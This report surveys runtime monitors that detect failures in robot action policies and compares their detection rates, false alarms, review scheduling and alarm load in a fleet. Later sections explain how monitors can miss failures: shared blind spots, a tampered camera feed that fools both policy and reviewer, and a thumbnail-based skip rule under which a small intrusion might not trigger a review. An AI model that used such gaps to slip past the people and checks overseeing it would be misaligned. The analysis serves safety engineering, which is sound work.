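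The monitor computes two scores. One is high if the run so far doesn't resemble the beginning of the recording, and the other stays high if the complete sequence never appears. A robot that freezes at the start gets a low first score, but its second score stays high. If either score stays above its threshold for three seconds, the monitor stops the robot. The monitor ignores the first two seconds, so it can't stop the robot until five seconds into the run.

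Darwish and colleagues tested this monitor on four policies in ten simulated kitchen tasks with reworded instructions. It stopped 87% to 100% of failed runs, though the 100% is for π0.5, which failed only 11 times. It also wrongly stopped 3% to 5% of successful runs. The median stopping times for failed runs were 5 to 12 seconds into a 20-second limit. In one run, the policy's attention shifted to the plate and away from the bowl and drawer it was supposed to use, and the monitor stopped the robot at 5.0 seconds.

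In most of the failures that the monitor didn't catch, attention was normal because the policy attended to the right object but the gripper missed it. An attention monitor is therefore well suited to detecting when a robot reaches for the wrong object, such as the cream cheese instead of the soup, but it may not detect when the robot drops the right one.

Another approach uses only the motion targets. Successive action chunks overlap in time, so a monitor can compare what two chunks specify for the same moment. Large differences suggest that the policy is behaving erratically. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) pairs this check with a vision-language model that looks for a lack of progress, since a robot can also fail while moving consistently. With π0.5, the consistency check alone detected 82% of failures in Darwish and colleagues' kitchen tasks but did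 no better than chance in Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulations. A developer can't assume that a monitor's published accuracy will hold for other tasks.

### Watching through the cameras

A monitor that uses only camera images works with any policy, including one whose developer doesn't give access to its activations. The monitor in *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) takes the instruction and the eight most recent sets of images from two or three cameras. It outputs the current phase of the task, such as "pick" or "place", and the probabilities that something has failed and that the task is complete. Each check takes 180 to 200 milliseconds, so the monitor can run about five checks a second.

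The model first learned from 25 hours of unlabelled robot recordings, partly by predicting what the cameras would show next. With only 52 labelled runs, it then identified phases correctly 93.1% of the time. Detecting failures took more data. The model scored 46 out of 100 with 52 labelled runs and 72 with 100 runs, on a measure that both missed failures and false alarms reduce.

In 40 trials on a real two-armed robot that packed reels into a tote, the monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of them by itself. The monitor raised no false alarms, but a monitor that raised one in 7% of trials would still have a 5% chance of raising none in 40 trials.

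General vision-language models can do the same job without training for each task, but less accurately. Ajith and colleagues gave Gemini Robotics ER 2 a few labelled examples and tested it on the same recordings. It identified the phase correctly 74.7% of the time and scored 33 out of 100 for detecting failures. Google says ER 2 can now use raw video to catch spills, slips and misalignments during a task. Google's charts, as transcribed in *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), show that ER 2 was 82.4% accurate at judging from video whether a task had succeeded.

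Large models also need time to respond, so developers have to decide what the robot does meanwhile. In *VoLo* (2026), one vision-language model plans the subtasks and monitors the robot while it moves. If the model needs longer to reason mid-task, the system holds the robot still.

The table summarises the monitors. Their results come from different tasks, so they are not a ranking.

| Monitor | Input | Output | Check rate | Measured result |
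|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Activations | Failure score | Every new chunk | 72–77% of failures, 5% false alarms |
| Progress Probe | Activations | Fraction of task remaining | Every new chunk | 64% of failures, 5% false alarms |
| OGAM | Attention and object outlines | Match with a successful run | Every 0.2 to 1 s | 87–100% of failures, 3–5% false stops |
| RoboMonitor | Camera images and instruction | Phase, failure, completion | About 5 a second | 15 of 18 real failures, no false alarms |
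| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | Video | Success or failure | Up to one new frame a second when streaming | 82.4% of judgements correct |

### Fast checks and slow verdicts

A high check rate doesn't guarantee a fast alarm. OGAM updates its scores up to five times a second but waits for three seconds of trouble before it stops the robot. On the failures it detected, the Progress Probe raised its alarm, on average, 60% of the way through the run. A typical excessive force in Fan and colleagues' simulated kitchens lasted 0.2 seconds, so it would be over long before either monitor responded. Torque caps and protective stops have to handle forces that brief.

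These monitors also mostly detect task failure rather than danger. OGAM and the Progress Probe treat successful runs as normal, even those that break a safety limit, as many did in Fan and colleagues' kitchens. Such a monitor is unlikely to raise an alarm when a robot shoves a salt shaker aside but still puts the bowl in the right place on time. Developers could remove violent runs from the data that define normal behaviour, but they would need force measurements to find them.

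### GPT-6 Astra as a reviewer of chunks

The systems described so far use small models to check continuously. *FastHarness* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a large model and lets it skip checks. The robot is a simulated pair of arms controlled by π0.5, a policy that proposes motion targets in chunks of 50. The robot executes up to 15 targets from each chunk, which takes up to 0.6 seconds at 25 Hz. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can act as a gate reviewer, approving or correcting individual chunks before the robot executes them.

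An earlier system, GPT-as-Policy, reviewed every chunk. FastHarness keeps a record of reviewed successes and failures for each stage of a task, such as grasping or placing, and uses it to set the interval between reviews:

interval in chunks = 1 + 19 × r² × min(6, n / 2), with the second term rounded down

Here n is the number of reviewed outcomes in that stage, and r is a cautious estimate of the success rate, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. Two successes out of two therefore give a much lower r than 50 out of 50. The table gives a few values.

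| Reviewed outcomes in the stage | r | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 success | not used yet | 1 chunk |
| 2 successes | 0.34 | 3 chunks |
| 3 successes | 0.44 | 6 chunks |
| 4 successes | 0.51 | 10 chunks |
| 1 failure, then 3 successes | 0.30 | 4 chunks |

With an interval of three chunks, two chunks can follow a reviewed one without review. After a failure, the interval returns to one chunk until the stage has three successes in a row. A separate rule requires a review at least every 120 control steps, which is 4.8 seconds or eight full chunks. In a stage with four straight successes, this limit therefore applies instead of the formula. π0.5 still computes each new chunk from current images, even when nobody reviews it.

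Several signals force an earlier review:

- the start of a run, or a scene that doesn't match the stored examples
- uncertainty in the previous review
- an arm that has stopped moving, or another warning about the proposed motion
- a scene similar to one in which something went wrong before
- a random audit, with a probability of 3%

If a review finds an error, GPT-6 Astra reviews every chunk until the robot has corrected the error. In one run, it found before the gripper opened that the next chunk would release a toy rabbit outside the basket. In another, a bottle slipped from the gripper and the robot picked it up again.

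#### Results on four tasks

Lin and colleagues tested the system on building a tower, folding clothes, disposing of bottles and sorting objects. Its average success was 97.19%, compared with 80% for GPT-as-Policy. Between the first run and the last five, average time per run fell from 85.5 to 52.0 minutes, and the number of tokens (pieces of text and image data) that GPT-6 Astra processed fell by 57.2%.

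The improvement in success is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 80% comes from the separate report on GPT-as-Policy, which tested each task only five times. Its 60% on building a tower is three successes out of five. FastHarness succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts at the tower and all nine at sorting. It did slightly worse than GPT-as-Policy at folding clothes, succeeding in 19 of 20 attempts compared with five of five. The savings in time and tokens are better supported, because they come from comparing the same system before and after it gained experience.

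Time is a bigger obstacle than cost. Each of these runs contains at most 44 seconds of robot motion, but the later ones took 52 minutes on average. Lin and colleagues break down the time for two tasks, in which communication with the reviewer took up 82.0% and 89.7% of the total. Recovering the dropped bottle took 480 seconds, with about two seconds of motion and five reviews. That is over a minute and a half per review, much longer than people took in the driving studies.

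The simulated bottle stays put during all this, but a real one could roll off the table. Lin and colleagues used a very high reasoning setting. A lower setting or a smaller model could respond faster, but they didn't test how many errors either would miss.

In one failed attempt at folding clothes, GPT-6 Astra carried out 20 reviews, none of which triggered a recovery, and the run scored 0.2. Each chunk may have looked reasonable while the whole fold went wrong. A person could similarly approve "put the tea towel on the hob" and "turn the left knob" separately without noticing that together they could start a fire.

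### The last moment to intervene

To prevent an injury, a reviewer needs to know what is wrong and how much time is left to act. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) include the question of timing in ASIMOV-2.0, the benchmark they present in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* They generated realistic videos, 5 to 10 seconds long, from hospital injury reports and kept 287. In 94, someone faces a realistic risk of injury. The other 193 show no such risk, though some look dangerous.

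For each video, five people marked the last moment when a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury, and the models had to identify the same moment. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average and came within half a second in 56% of videos. The researchers kept only videos on which the five people roughly agreed, but the five answers could still have a standard deviation of up to one second, so a half-second window is about as strict a test as those answers can support.

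For the person in danger, a robot acting half a second late is much worse than one acting half a second early, because acting after the last useful moment can't prevent the harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to name earlier moments than GPT-5. The test measures whether a model names the right moment in a video, not how long it takes to answer.

Those models are now more than a year old. At the time, smaller and faster models generally did worse, which was a problem for robots that need quick answers. ER 2 is based on a fast model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to Google DeepMind's model card. Utomo reports that it scored 93.0% on a test of detecting people within one metre, up from 51.1% for ER 1.6. Google also reports that ER 2 halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear. Detecting nearby people is a different test from ASIMOV-2.0's, and a person can be in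 danger from boiling oil with no robot within a metre.

Google's newer benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests how well the planner supervises the action policy. Parada says it measures whether the model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human intervention when uncertain. Neither of Google's launch posts includes scores for these abilities. Asking for help may be the hardest to score well, because a model that asks about every step never misses a danger but is useless as an assistant.

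### Choosing a threshold

Most monitors produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be before the robot stops or a person receives an alarm. A low threshold catches more failures and causes more false alarms. If the score can be converted into a probability of failure p, the choice depends on the cost of a missed failure, M, and of a needless stop, F. Stopping is worthwhile when

p > F / (F + M)

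If a needless stop wastes three minutes and a broken glass takes 30 minutes to clean up, the robot should stop whenever the probability of a breakage exceeds 3/33, or about 9%. A serious injury is so much worse than a needless stop that the threshold would be close to zero, and the robot would hardly move. Fixed limits on speed and force protect against injury better than an estimated probability does.

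Darwish and colleagues set their threshold using only π0.5's 119 successful runs. They calculated a deviation score for each run, sorted the scores from lowest to highest and chose the 114th. Five successes, or 4.2%, score above it, which is also the rate of false stops they measured. The method can limit false alarms fairly well if future tasks resemble the recorded ones, but it doesn't control how many failures the monitor misses.

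The false-stop rate also depends on whether it is measured per run or per check, and on how long the runs are. The 4.2% figure applies to runs of at most 20 seconds. A four-minute kitchen run has twelve 20-second stretches, and if each had an independent 4% chance of a false stop, 39% of good runs would stop at least once. A rate per check is even more misleading. With five checks a second and a false alarm in one check out of a thousand, 70% of good four-minute runs would have at least one false alarm, again if the errors were independent.

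### Alarms in a fleet of ten robots

Suppose ten household robots each do 60 short tasks a day, 600 in total. A monitor detects 90% of failures and gives a false alarm in 4% of successful tasks, roughly as OGAM did. The table shows an average day for three levels of robot reliability.

| Tasks that fail | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | False share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
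| 10% | 54 | 22 | 6 | 29% |
| 5% | 27 | 23 | 3 | 46% |
| 1% | 5 | 24 | fewer than 1 | 81% |

As the robots improve, the number of false alarms hardly changes, so they make up a growing share of all alarms. At a 1% failure rate, four out of five calls are unnecessary. A person who gets used to that will probably start dismissing alarms without looking closely, including the real ones. Developers who improve a policy should therefore also recalibrate its monitor.

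At a failure rate of 5%, one person receives about 50 alarms. If each takes three minutes, that is two and a half hours of work in an eight-hour day. Alarms don't arrive at regular intervals, and if they come at random, there is about a one in four chance that another robot raises an alarm while the person is still dealing with the first. The second robot has to stay in a safe waiting state until the person is free. A hundred such robots would need more than three people handling alarms full time.

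A second machine reviewer can reduce the number of calls to a person. Suppose the robot stops at each alarm and a model like ER 2 checks the video before anyone receives a call. If the model is right 82.4% of the time for both correct and false alarms, the person gets about 26 calls instead of 50. However, the model also dismisses about five real failures, so the number missed rises from three to eight. A developer could accept the extra misses when the failure is a badly folded towel, but send every alarm near the hob straight to a person.

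Whether the monitor stops the robot before calling a person matters more than the exact response times. If the monitor only notifies a remote reviewer, the robot may keep moving for several seconds before the reviewer responds. If the monitor stops the robot first, the reviewer can take a minute to decide whether it should continue.

### When the reviewer makes the same mistake

The main objection to machine reviewers is that they may fail when the policy does. A monitor that reads π0.5's activations depends on π0.5's interpretation of the scene, so it can repeat the policy's mistake, as a predicted video can. A separate model can also be misled if it receives the same images. GPT-6 Astra and π0.5 both use the three cameras on the simulated robot, so an object hidden from all three is hidden from both models. When one model plans the task and judges its progress, as in *VoLo*, a mistake about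 the goal can affect both the plan and the assessment of progress. An attacker who alters the camera feed may deceive both the policy and its reviewer.

FastHarness also has a weak point in the step that decides whether to call the reviewer. That step compares the current scene with stored examples, using an eight-by-eight-pixel thumbnail from each camera and the positions of the joints and grippers. If everything else matches a stored example exactly, an object that fills one thumbnail pixel and changes its brightness by half produces a measured difference of 0.036, which is below the 0.06 threshold for an unfamiliar scene. A child's hand at the edge of the picture might therefore not trigger a review, although GPT-6 Astra could easily recognise it in the full image.

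One reply is that reviewing is often easier than acting, so a model can catch even its own mistakes. In Samarakoon and colleagues' tests, self-checks stopped most of the misleading notes. A second look helps most when the first mistake was careless, and much less when the note is convincing.

Another reply is to combine reviewers that use different information. In tests on Bhardwaj and colleagues' real arm, the probe did much better than Robometer, a model that judges progress from video, on the block-stacking task but much worse on the coffee-bean-pouring task. A force sensor doesn't use images, so it avoids errors in interpreting them, and a separate camera can show the real scene if someone has tampered with the robot's own camera.

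A second monitor helps less when it misses the same failures as the first. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of the fleet's 30 daily failures. If their misses are unrelated, a failure gets past both about once every three days. If they miss the same failures, three get past both every day, and the second monitor adds only false alarms. Separate accuracy figures don't show how much the misses overlap, so developers need to test both monitors on the same failures and count how many get past both.

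People can also check a random sample of the runs that raised no alarm. In the fleet with a 5% failure rate, about 550 tasks a day would raise no alarm, and three of those would have failed. Someone who watches 18 recordings a day would find one of these failures about every ten days. That is slow, but it can reveal a kind of failure that none of the monitors detects.
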